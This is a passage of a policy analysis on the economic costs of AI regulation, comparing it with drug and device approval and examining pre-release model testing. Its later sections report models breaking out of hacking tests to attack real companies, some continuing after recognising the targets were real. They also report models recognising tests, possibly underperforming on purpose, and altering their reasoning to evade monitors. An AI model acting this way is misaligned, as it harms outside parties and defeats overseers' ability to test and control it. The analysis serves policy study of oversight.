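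The lack of a significant change is also weak evidence that the Act is harmless. Approvals and patents come years after the decisions that lead to them. Makers of medical devices already needed approval before they could sell, so the Act added less to their work than it would for a maker of recruitment software. Its duties for AI built into medical devices will not apply until August 2028. If investors react as late as they did to the GDPR, Graham and Nur Akcan looked too early. The same reasoning makes the decline reported in the Milan thesis more surprising, because entrepreneurs would have had to react more strongly to a first draft than venture capitalists did to a finished law.

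### The forecast that AI companies would leave California

In August 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, the consultancy Encina Advisors predicted that large parts of the state's AI industry would close or move away if the bill passed. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the coalition against the bill, publicised the forecast in its newsletter, CalChamber Alert, in an article titled *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*.

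The forecast's main reason was that the bill would leave companies unsure when they could be sued. To show what was at stake, it reported that start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area had received $27.4 billion in 2023, more than half of the world's investment in AI start-ups. One AI-related sector employed 111,259 people in California at 3,496 workplaces and paid them $24 billion. These figures show how much the state would lose if the whole industry left, but not how much of it would leave. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so few of those workplaces belonged to companies it would have covered.

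Governor Newsom's veto meant that nobody could test the prediction. SB 53, which replaced the bill, has applied since January 2026 without any sign of the collapse Encina described. Anthropic, one of the San Francisco companies the law covers, more than tripled its quarterly revenue between the first and third quarters. That growth came from worldwide demand for its models and could have hidden a modest cost of regulation.

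SB 53 is also much weaker than SB 1047. It has no audits or shutdown requirement, so a company that would have left over the earlier bill might reasonably stay. The first year does show that developers can operate under a disclosure law, which many of them were largely following before it existed. A developer would have gained little by moving to New York or Illinois, since both states have adopted nearly the same duties.

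### Why nobody has isolated the effect of frontier rules

Demirer and colleagues could compare thousands of European firms with thousands of American ones. SB 53 covers perhaps eight companies, and nearly every other company in the industry is too small for a fair comparison. With so few, a single company can determine the result. If seven of the eight grew by 20% in a year and the eighth by 300%, average growth would be 55%, but only 20% without the eighth. No statistical method can isolate the effect of a $1 million compliance bill from such data.

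Investment totals have the same weakness. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. In Europe, computing infrastructure appeared to receive 65% of AI venture capital in 2025, but most of that was investment from one country into one other. The share fell to 28% when only the EU's 27 members were counted. A researcher who used the Europe-wide figures to measure the AI Act's effect could be measuring a few investors' decisions about data centres.

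Timing also makes the AI Act's effect hard to isolate. The same paper tracks a published index of AI hiring, whose median across 27 countries fell from 3.4 in 2020 to minus 1.3 in 2021, stayed negative until 2023, and jumped to 6.8 in 2024. The fall coincided with the Commission's proposal of the Act in 2021, and the jump with the Act's entry into force in 2024, but the pandemic, the 2022 drop in technology shares and the arrival of ChatGPT are all more plausible causes.

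American companies are no longer a clean comparison group, either. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, described in Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026), 47% of the firms that mentioned the Act in their public documents were headquartered outside the EU. A firm can mention the Act without changing its products to comply. But if American companies do change their products, comparing Europe with the United States will understate the Act's cost, because both groups bear some of it.

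The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Under the GDPR, website traffic fell further as regulators began to enforce the law, so the first-year effects of the frontier rules may be a poor guide to their later effects.

Researchers could get a better answer sooner from launch dates. Developers usually release the same model in many countries, so researchers could record how many days later each model reached Europe than the United States, before and after August 2026. ChatGPT and the investment boom would affect both dates equally, so they would not distort the comparison. Launch dates for the same developers' models below the EU's threshold would show how much of any delay came from privacy or competition law rather than the AI Act. Even eight developers, each releasing several models a year, would provide a few dozen launches to compare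 within two years.

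## What other industries show about approval before sale

For decades, governments have required companies to test medicines and medical devices before selling them, so economists have been able to measure how many new products appeared and whether users were better off. Stricter approval meant fewer new products in both markets, but for heart stents the information from testing was worth the wait. Which result applies better to AI depends on what the rule required of the product and whom a bad product harmed.

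### New drugs after 1962

Until 1962 an American company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within 180 days that the company had not shown it was safe. Congress then also required proof that the drug worked, removed the deadline and let the FDA regulate trials on people. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted the drugs with a chemical formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

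To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted a model to the years before it, using the size of the prescription market and spending on doctors. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the 1960s. But it was based on only 15 yearly observations, and the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law. A comparison with Britain is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the model. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

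The loss of those drugs matters only if they were useful, so Peltzman estimated how much more buyers would have paid for new drugs than they did pay. One year's new drugs gave buyers $51.9 million of this value annually before the law and $9.9 million after it. The $42 million difference recurs for as long as the drugs stay in use, so its present value at a 10% discount rate is $420 million.

Peltzman then looked for savings from patients no longer buying useless drugs. Drugs launched in 1960–62 had the same 8.3% share of prescriptions in their categories after four years as after one. If many of these older drugs had been useless, their share should have fallen as doctors found out and stopped prescribing them. He put the net loss at $330 million to $400 million a year, about the same as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

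Some of his own evidence is more favorable to the law. Using the American Medical Association's drug reviews, he marked every drug that might be ineffective or worse value than an alternative. These made up 16 of 80 drugs from before the law and 9 of 94 from after it, so the suspect share fell by about half. He discounted this because the money wasted on such drugs had fallen only about as much as the value of new drugs in general. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" policy specialists gave attempts to weigh the law's costs and benefits.

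Peltzman measured the cost of the 1962 law, which added proof of effectiveness and an open-ended review to an existing safety test. His paper leaves out drug safety, which he treated separately. This limits its use in the AI debate, because the FDA had kept thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects in Europe, off the American market under the older law. Amodei's proposal to test models for four dangers is closer to the older law, while Marcus's proposal to weigh a model's benefits against its risks is closer to the 1962 law.

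His method also relies on buyers noticing when a product is bad. Patients and doctors can often tell that a drug doesn't work, but demand for an AI model doesn't measure the harm to outsiders that frontier rules are meant to prevent.

### Heart stents in Europe and the United States

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compares the American and European markets for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open arteries of the heart, from 2004 to 2013. In the United States, companies had to prove that a stent was safe and effective, while in Europe private certifiers checked only its safety. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11, and the stents that reached the United States arrived ten months later than in Europe.

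European doctors also knew less about the stents they were choosing. Companies had published a clinical trial for 85% of the stents approved in the United States, compared with 20% of those sold only in Europe. The American trials were 4.7 times as large.

Some stents on sale in Europe were also going through American trials and others weren't, so Grennan and Town could compare the two groups to estimate the value of the extra testing. European doctors' use of the stents undergoing trials became steadier and grew on average. Use of the others showed neither change. The most likely explanation is that doctors were learning from the American trials. They learned almost nothing from everyday use, because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient had received and how the patient did afterward.

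Grennan and Town estimated that Europe would have gained 5–8% in total value if its stent trials had lasted at least six months longer. They could not tell whether the American rules differed from the best possible ones. Their results cover stents that companies had already developed and omit any that strict rules discouraged companies from inventing.

They also estimated a gain of 19% if monitoring after sale could teach doctors as much as a trial at no extra cost. An AI developer is better placed than a stent maker to monitor its product, because it can record how people use a model on its own servers. Such monitoring works well for frequent, small failures, but it comes too late if the failure is an epidemic.

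The gain came from better evidence, which a longer approval process doesn't always produce. Europe has since tightened its rules, and *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that companies now wait a median of about 19 to 22 months for a certificate. A substantial share of that time goes on preliminary checks and issuing the certificate, neither of which tests the device. The figures come from an industry survey whose respondents chose to take part.

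### The first device of its kind

Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA approval than later ones. That implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market.

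The delay had more to do with whether the FDA had said what evidence it wanted than with the technology's novelty, which mattered little. In an earlier version of the work, Stern (2014) found that formal guidance cut later approval times by about 40%. An article from Smith School of Business, *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, gives the saving as 6.1 months across nine devices. The sample is small, and the FDA may publish guidance only once it understands a product, in which case experience explains part of the saving. Stern also found that companies short of cash were less often first to market.

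Every frontier model is to some extent the first of its kind, so developers could face the pioneer's delay with each new one. Publishing criteria would be an inexpensive way to shorten that delay. The White House instead kept its testing framework secret in August 2026.

### Invention and safety after deregulation

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for medical devices. The agency sorts devices into three classes. A Class III device usually needs clinical evidence, and approval costs $75 million on average, according to a survey of mostly young companies. For a Class II device, the maker usually has to show only that the device resembles one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million. For a Class I device, registering the factory is generally enough.

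Rogers compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it did not move. After a move from Class III to Class II, patents and new devices rose by 140% to 337%, depending on the comparison group. The starting numbers were small. Before the move, a typical device type produced eight patents a year, and a new company entered its market about once a decade. Entry rose by 600%, to about seven companies a decade. The least experienced companies increased their submissions most.

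Moving devices from Class II to Class I had a weaker effect on invention. Patents rose by 62%, but the increase was not statistically significant against Rogers's preferred comparison group. The price of medical procedures that used the devices fell by 32%, or by 14% when human coders, rather than a language model, matched devices to procedures.

Safety improved after these moves to Class I, with 61–71% fewer hospitalisations from device problems. Rogers attributes this to the threat of lawsuits. In the 1990s FDA clearance gave makers of many Class II devices substantial protection in court, which they lost when their products moved to Class I. Safety improved more at large companies, which had more to lose, than at small ones. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, safety did not change, and their makers had no such protection to lose.

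The estimated size of these effects changed as Rogers revised the paper. The table compares the current version of *Regulating the Innovators* with an earlier one, Rogers (2023).

| Change after deregulation | November 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patents and new devices, Class III to II | Up 189–470% | Up 140–337% |
| New companies, Class III to II | Up 840–1,000% | Up 600% |
| Citations per patent, Class II to I | Up 330–1,070% | Up 87% |
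| Hospitalisations, Class II to I | Down 93–97% | Down 61–71% |
| Yearly benefit of deregulating all Class II devices | $132 billion | Not in the main text |

The direction of each result held, but the exact percentages are unreliable. The estimate for all Class II devices was especially unstable. *Regulating the Innovators*, a Cato Institute research brief on a February 2023 version, put it at up to $55 billion, less than half the figure nine months later. The results for moves from Class III to Class II come from only 12 device types.

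Opponents of AI regulation can fairly cite Rogers for the claim that approval costs suppress invention, especially by newcomers. The safety result is much harder to apply to AI. The FDA chose devices with good safety records to deregulate, and Rogers calls review before sale a "compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking innovations". Devices moved out of Class III also tended to become safer only if the type had existed for about 30 years, while younger types tended to become more dangerous. That cut-off is rough, but ChatGPT, at four years old, is well below it.

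The liability result applies more directly. A legislature that required developers to test their models and in return protected them from lawsuits could weaken their reasons to be careful. A law that left liability unchanged would avoid this.

### French firms with 49 employees

Rules other than approval requirements can also discourage invention. French labour law adds a range of duties once a company has 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021) argued that this works as a tax on growth. A company with 45 employees has less reason to attempt an invention, because success may push it past 50.

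They found a sharp drop in the share of companies that innovate just below the threshold. When demand for their products grew, companies just below it increased their patenting less than others did. They fitted a model of the whole economy to these data and estimated that the duties act like a 2.5% tax on profit and reduce innovation by about 5.4%. The loss was in small improvements, and radical inventions did not decline.

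A developer near the $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws could face a burden of similar size. The $2.1 million estimated earlier for crossing the threshold would be 2.1% of a $100 million profit. That share would fall to about 0.2% if profit grew to $1 billion, whereas the cost of French labour duties rises with the number of staff. A French manufacturer may also stay near 50 employees for decades, but few AI developers will stay near $500 million in sales for long. The French result is a better warning about thresholds for ordinary businesses, such as makers of hiring software.

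### A supervised trial for financial start-ups

Supervision can also make a young company easier to fund. In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a "sandbox" in which companies could try new financial products on a limited number of real customers under its supervision. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020) that companies that entered raised 15% more capital afterwards than those that did not, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by half.

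The regulator picked the participants, so they may have been more promising to begin with. Cornelli and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing early participants with companies that the regulator admitted later. They concluded that the sandbox gave investors better information and reduced uncertainty about the rules. They measured funding, and a rise in funding doesn't show that customers were safer or products were better.

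Small AI companies that are unsure which rules apply to them might benefit in the same way, but frontier developers already raise billions without a regulator's endorsement. A sandbox also limits harm by limiting the number of customers. This works better for a faulty payment app than for a model that could help build a weapon, because it takes only one malicious user to misuse the model. Vetting users matters more for such a model, and Anthropic did this when it offered Mythos only to selected partners.

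### Environmental rules and the Porter hypothesis

As Abiri notes, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that a well-designed environmental rule can prompt inventions that repay some of the cost of compliance, or even more than the full cost. Economists distinguish a weak form of this Porter hypothesis, in which rules lead companies to do more research or obtain more patents, from a strong form, in which the companies also become more profitable or productive.

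The evidence for the weak form is fairly good, though it depends on the measure. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, found that American industries spent more on research after their compliance costs rose, but saw little sign of more patents. Lanoie and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance*, studied about 4,200 factories and other facilities in seven countries and found strong support for the weak form but none for the strong form.

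Cohen and Tubb (2018) reached a similar view of the strong form in a meta-analysis that statistically combined results from 103 publications on environmental rules and competitiveness. The most common result was no significant effect in either direction. Positive effects were more likely for regions or countries than for single companies, and when researchers allowed time for the rule to work.

The classifier that Anthropic trained to get Fable 5 back on sale fits the weak form. A government order prompted this safety invention, but it did not make the product more attractive to most customers.

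Environmental standards and approval rules also differ in how they treat old products. A limit on emissions can apply to every factory, so a company with a cleaner process gains on its rivals. An approval rule mainly delays new products and leaves older ones on sale. Requiring a test before each AI model's release would have the same effect, so Peltzman's and Rogers's results are a better guide to its cost than the Porter studies. A safety standard that applied to every model, including those already released, would give developers more reason to invent better safeguards.

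### How far a model resembles a medicine

Most of the cost of drug approval comes from long trials. Drug development took a couple of years in the early 1960s and most of a decade by 1976, according to a Cato Institute article. Nobody proposes testing an AI model for years, but developers have less time to make money from a model than drug companies have from a drug. Five years of trials take up a quarter of a 20-year patent. If a developer replaces its model after a year, a 30-day review takes up 8% of the model's commercial life, and Stern's 7.2 months would take up 60%. A review of a few weeks should therefore do much less damage than drug approval did, but one that grew to several months could do more.

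A drug trial has a defined patient group and an outcome chosen in advance, and the result still applies years later because the molecule has not changed. AI developers change their models and safeguards after release, and users keep finding new ways to get round the safeguards. An approval would therefore go out of date sooner, and regulators would have to repeat some of the work, so the approval system would cost more than estimates based on a single review suggest.

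The case for approval before sale is strongest for products that nobody can take back. A surgeon cannot easily remove a stent, while Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every user within hours. If a developer can monitor how people use a model and withdraw it, monitoring can replace some testing before release, as Grennan and Town's 19% estimate suggests. Developers can do neither with open-weight models, so a regulator with limited staff would do better to concentrate its pre-release testing on those models.

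A failure can also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Thalidomide led Congress to tighten the rules for every drug maker. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors and Germany decided to close its own. In aviation, the consequences have been more contained. When two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, regulators grounded that model and let other models keep flying.

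In June 2026, the government restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks after ordering Anthropic's off the market, which made AI look more like nuclear power. A serious attack could bring much wider restrictions. None of the studies of drugs and devices estimates the value of avoiding such restrictions, so they may understate what a good test is worth to developers whose models would have passed it.

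## Whether testing before release finds the dangers

Longer trials of heart stents were worthwhile because they taught doctors which stents worked. Similarly, testing an AI model before release is worth its cost only if the tests find dangers and somebody changes the model, its safeguards or its release as a result. This happened several times in 2025 and 2026. The tests also missed serious faults, and some did harm when the models being tested broke into the systems of uninvolved companies.

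### What testers do

A test for dangerous abilities measures what a model could do for an attacker without its safeguards, so testers usually switch them off. The standard hacking exercise is "capture the flag", in which the model has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic began with a set of 40 such exercises in February 2025, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Other tests simulate a whole attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses an imaginary corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, an estimated 20 hours of work for a person. OpenAI also tests whether a model could speed up AI research, for instance by asking it to work out why one of the company's experiments failed.

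Testers then try to defeat the safeguards with a "jailbreak", a way of prompting the model that gets it to do something it should refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's published report on the new model's tests, describes two methods. One uses a fixed set of hostile prompts. The other uses automated attackers that change their approach based on the model's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. This standard is demanding because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

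Behaviour tests check whether a model does harm that nobody asked for, such as deleting data, exceeding its instructions or lying about its work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside organisations do some of this work. *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says* (Pan) reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. METR, a non-profit, also examines models and companies' claims about them, but its access varies widely. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic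 could veto publication. For a later investigation, Anthropic agreed to let METR read test records and question employees about confidential matters for at least eight weeks. A law that required "outside review" without specifying access could result in either arrangement.

### Findings that changed a release

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against weapons-related misuse, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help a novice.

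The clearest case from 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview. It was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's results. Goldman (2026) reported that Anthropic had at first judged models of this class too dangerous to release because they were good at finding software flaws. Two months later, Anthropic sold a model of this class to the public as Fable 5, with classifiers that deliberately blocked many harmless requests to leave a margin for error.

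Before anyone outside OpenAI could use GPT-6 Astra, staff decided that the model might reach the highest level of hacking ability on the company's scale. They then encrypted its weights, monitored everything it did with software tools and paused work that did not meet the new rules. They also required the model to pass behaviour tests before most employees could use it. Tests of GPT-6.2 showed weaker resistance to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted which risky requests the models would refuse. In July 2026 the company had also paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

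Developers wrote most of these accounts and chose the level of danger that would trigger a change. The accounts are good evidence that tests can find dangerous abilities, because AISI independently measured them in Mythos, but weaker evidence that the new safeguards were sufficient.

### The jailbreak that testers did not find

Anthropic reported that testers spent thousands of hours trying to jailbreak Fable 5 before its launch and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The testers missed the narrower weakness that Amazon's researchers found, which led to the June shutdown.

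Anthropic considers the weakness minor because it believes the technique let through only harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Testers will always miss some jailbreaks, because users together have far more time. If a million people each spent one minute on the first day trying to break a new model, they would put in nearly 17,000 hours. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every attempt. A law would therefore have to tolerate minor weaknesses and define "minor", perhaps with the severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies.

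### Break-ins during tests

Between January and July 2026, models from four American developers entered real organisations' systems while taking hacking tests.

| Developer | What happened | How the models got online | First public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network | They exploited an unknown software flaw | 21 July |
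| Anthropic | Four Claude models attacked outside systems in four separate incidents | Testers had left internet access open by mistake | 30 July; the fourth on 9 September |
| Meta | A model hacked another company | Testers had left internet access open by mistake | 5 August |
| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems | Testers had left internet access open by mistake | 18 September |

OpenAI's incident was the most elaborate. The company was testing several models on 898 very hard hacking exercises, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents looking for the answers elsewhere got online, exchanged discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, which they guessed might hold the solutions. Some carried on for days after they had the right answer because they wrongly expected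 the grading software to check how they had obtained it. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant those observations were, and the tests resumed.

At Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data and kept going after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. A third model, built for internal research, stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran that part of the test,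 the model usually continued the attack.

Gemini also confused a fictional company with a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and found working credentials online in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time it detected the mistake.

Government testers had trouble too. AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5 (quoted in Schneier 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, had not told them what they were forbidden to do there.

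One contractor, Irregular, ran the exercises behind the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so a single set of mistakes affected three developers. A law requiring every frontier developer to use one of a few approved testers could spread such mistakes further unless it also set rules for containing the models. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure for this reason. Containment can prevent at least the simpler failures. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. METR (2026) initially searched its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

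### Harm before release

A rule that requires testing before release covers only models that a developer plans to release. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that the company never intended to sell. Senator Warner's proposed board would have 45 days' access to models before release, so it would never have seen this prototype.

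Legislators could instead require the checks before a developer's staff first use a model widely, which is when OpenAI now runs them, or before anyone gives it hacking tools. This would cover more of the risk but slow developers more. Engineers rely on new models for their own work, and OpenAI acknowledged that the controls it imposed after the incident slowed its research. A containment standard for the test environment would cause less delay, since it would not hold up the model itself.

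The state laws deal with internal use mainly through written plans and risk summaries. California's duty to report incidents would probably not have covered the break-ins at Meta and Google, because they caused no reported injuries and fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. OpenAI's case is closer to being covered, because the law has a clause on models that deceive their developers.

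Running a test also achieves little if nobody reads the results. Anthropic's earliest incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, but the company didn't discover it until August. Its first search had covered 141,006 test runs but missed the relevant records. It then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases of similar severity.

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never set a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

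These figures suggest that finding the behaviour depended heavily on knowing what to look for. The first search found six runs with a break-in among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A tester who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in. A tester using an exercise designed to reveal the behaviour would have seen it in Mythos 5 almost at once. Requiring more tests of the existing kind would therefore have helped much less than requiring developers to investigate odd results and share them.

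### Models that recognise a test

A behaviour test is informative only if the model would act the same way in ordinary use. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that it recognised it was being tested about 13% of the time, either by telling the testers or by refusing to answer. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Anthropic's researchers then suppressed patterns inside the model that they associated with artificial situations. The model mentioned tests less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement.

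The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs that the model recognized tests than in GPT-6 Astra, and says the newer model is better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI's own biology tests showed slightly lower scores than before, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed the tests and held back. Differences between the tests could also explain the gap, and a regulator would have the same difficulty telling which explanation is right.

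Reading a model's written reasoning used to be one of the best ways to check for dangers. OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to measure how well its models could alter their reasoning on request. For reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. In most of the tests, researchers told the model to do this, so the results show that the models can alter their reasoning but not how often they do so unprompted.

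Models are not always good at gaming tests. In one test by Apollo Research, a model tried to work out what the testers were measuring and was completely wrong in about 70% of samples, Forkast reports. Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation. When Anthropic made parts of the record look more realistic and ran the model again, the model continued the attack until the evidence that it was not in a simulation was unambiguous. A model that behaves recklessly whenever it thinks it is being tested, and often mistakes real situations for tests, is also dangerous outside tests.

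Developers can also train a model for a published test, deliberately or by accident. The questions may end up in the training data, or engineers may train the model on similar ones until its score improves without much change in its behaviour elsewhere. The Hugging Face agents read the public research paper and code behind their test to work out the answers.

After that incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing an impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI ran a different simulation, with no access to real systems, and got the opposite ranking. Astra completed an attack on outside software projects in 29.2% of runs, and Sol did in 6.3%. Astra may have learned to respect the particular limit that OpenAI tested without learning the general rule. Unclear instructions are another possible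 cause, because the attacks became much rarer when AISI told the model that anything not on its list was off limits. Either way, a regulator who saw only OpenAI's result would have been too confident in Astra's safety.

### Secret tests, monitoring and incident reports

Secret tests that change often, such as those Demis Hassabis proposes, make it harder to train for the answers. OpenAI already does something similar on a small scale. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from an automated attacker that it did not use in training, and Astra still refused most of them. But secrecy does not stop a model from detecting that it is being tested. To prevent that, the tests have to look like ordinary work. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour of Sonnet 4.5 an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

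The most convincing way to make a hacking test look real is to connect it to the internet, as AISI did, but this makes the AI being tested harder to contain. Testers could build larger imitations of the internet, or record real tasks and replay them in isolation, but both cost more than the simple exercises used to estimate compliance costs.

Monitoring can catch dangers that tests miss, if the developer runs the model on its own servers. When Anthropic checked whether its current systems would have stopped the break-ins, it found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that can halt a model while it works also reliably caught the same kinds of behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Katie Moussouris,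 a security expert quoted in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), was surprised that the companies had not been watching their tests in real time. This kind of monitoring does not require developers to predict which danger will appear, so it may be a better use of a small safety budget than another set of tests.

The best argument for incident reports is how the break-ins came to light. OpenAI disclosed its own on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its records two days later, found three incidents by the next day and notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular then alerted the other developers. Two of the organisations Anthropic had attacked had not noticed. OpenAI's disclosure led to the discovery of failures at three other companies within weeks, though some were months old.

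Voluntary disclosure worked less well after that. Google had known about the Gemini hacks since late July but did not disclose them until The Wall Street Journal asked in September. It argued that disclosure was not warranted because the model had done no damage and had stopped, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki until Reuters reported it, according to the agency's *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst, The Decoder reports. A legal duty to disclose would need a lower threshold than California's to cover these incidents, and it would work only for those that somebody had detected.

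### The risk that remains without a duty to test

Some harm from released models has already been documented. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). *‘It’s here’* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Google disrupted a criminal group that had used AI to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted over eight months in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

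This evidence does not measure how much harm a legal duty to test would prevent. Anthropic had tested its models before criminals misused them, and the break-ins happened during tests. Researchers would need to compare similar models with and without a legal duty to isolate its effect, and no such comparison exists. Larger disasters are still only forecast. Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve, and OpenAI expects open-source models to reach similar hacking ability soon. The trend in test results supports both predictions, but it does not show how likely an attack that kills people or costs billions is.

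The value of a test is the expected harm from a dangerous model, multiplied by the chance that the test finds the danger and the chance that somebody acts on the finding. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of enabling a $100 billion attack, the tests would find the danger half the time, and the developer would then prevent the attack 80% of the time. The tests are worth $400 million, far more than the $1.5 million they might cost but less than half of the roughly $960 million that a 30-day delay cost in the earlier example. If they found the danger only one time in 20, they would still be worth $40 million. But if the risk were a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster, even tests that found the danger half the time would be worth only $400,000.

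Weak tests can therefore be worth their cost if the danger is real, but a long delay is justified only if the tests are also good. Researchers could measure how good the tests are by training a harmful behavior into a model, giving the model to testers who don't know what to look for, and counting how often they find it.

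## Whether developers would test and disclose without a law

Work that a developer would do without a law is neither a cost nor a benefit of the law. Some opponents of a testing law overlook this when they say both that it would cripple developers and that developers already test their models. Some supporters make the same mistake when they say that the law would cost almost nothing, because developers already do the work, but that public safety depends on it.

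If developers would do a share q of the required work without a law, a rule adds only the remaining share, 1 − q, of the cost and roughly the same share of the benefit. If a full testing programme costs a developer $10 million a year and prevents $100 million of expected harm, the rule adds $10 million × (1 − q) to the developer's annual cost and prevents roughly $100 million × (1 − q) of additional harm.

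| Share done anyway (q) | Cost the rule adds | Harm the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $50 million |
| 90% | $1 million | $10 million |

In every row, the rule prevents $10 of harm for each dollar it costs, so q changes the size of the rule's effect but not whether the rule is worth having. California's privacy agency applied this reasoning only to costs. It subtracted existing work from the cost of its regulations but raised its estimate of their benefits.

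### When costs and benefits come apart

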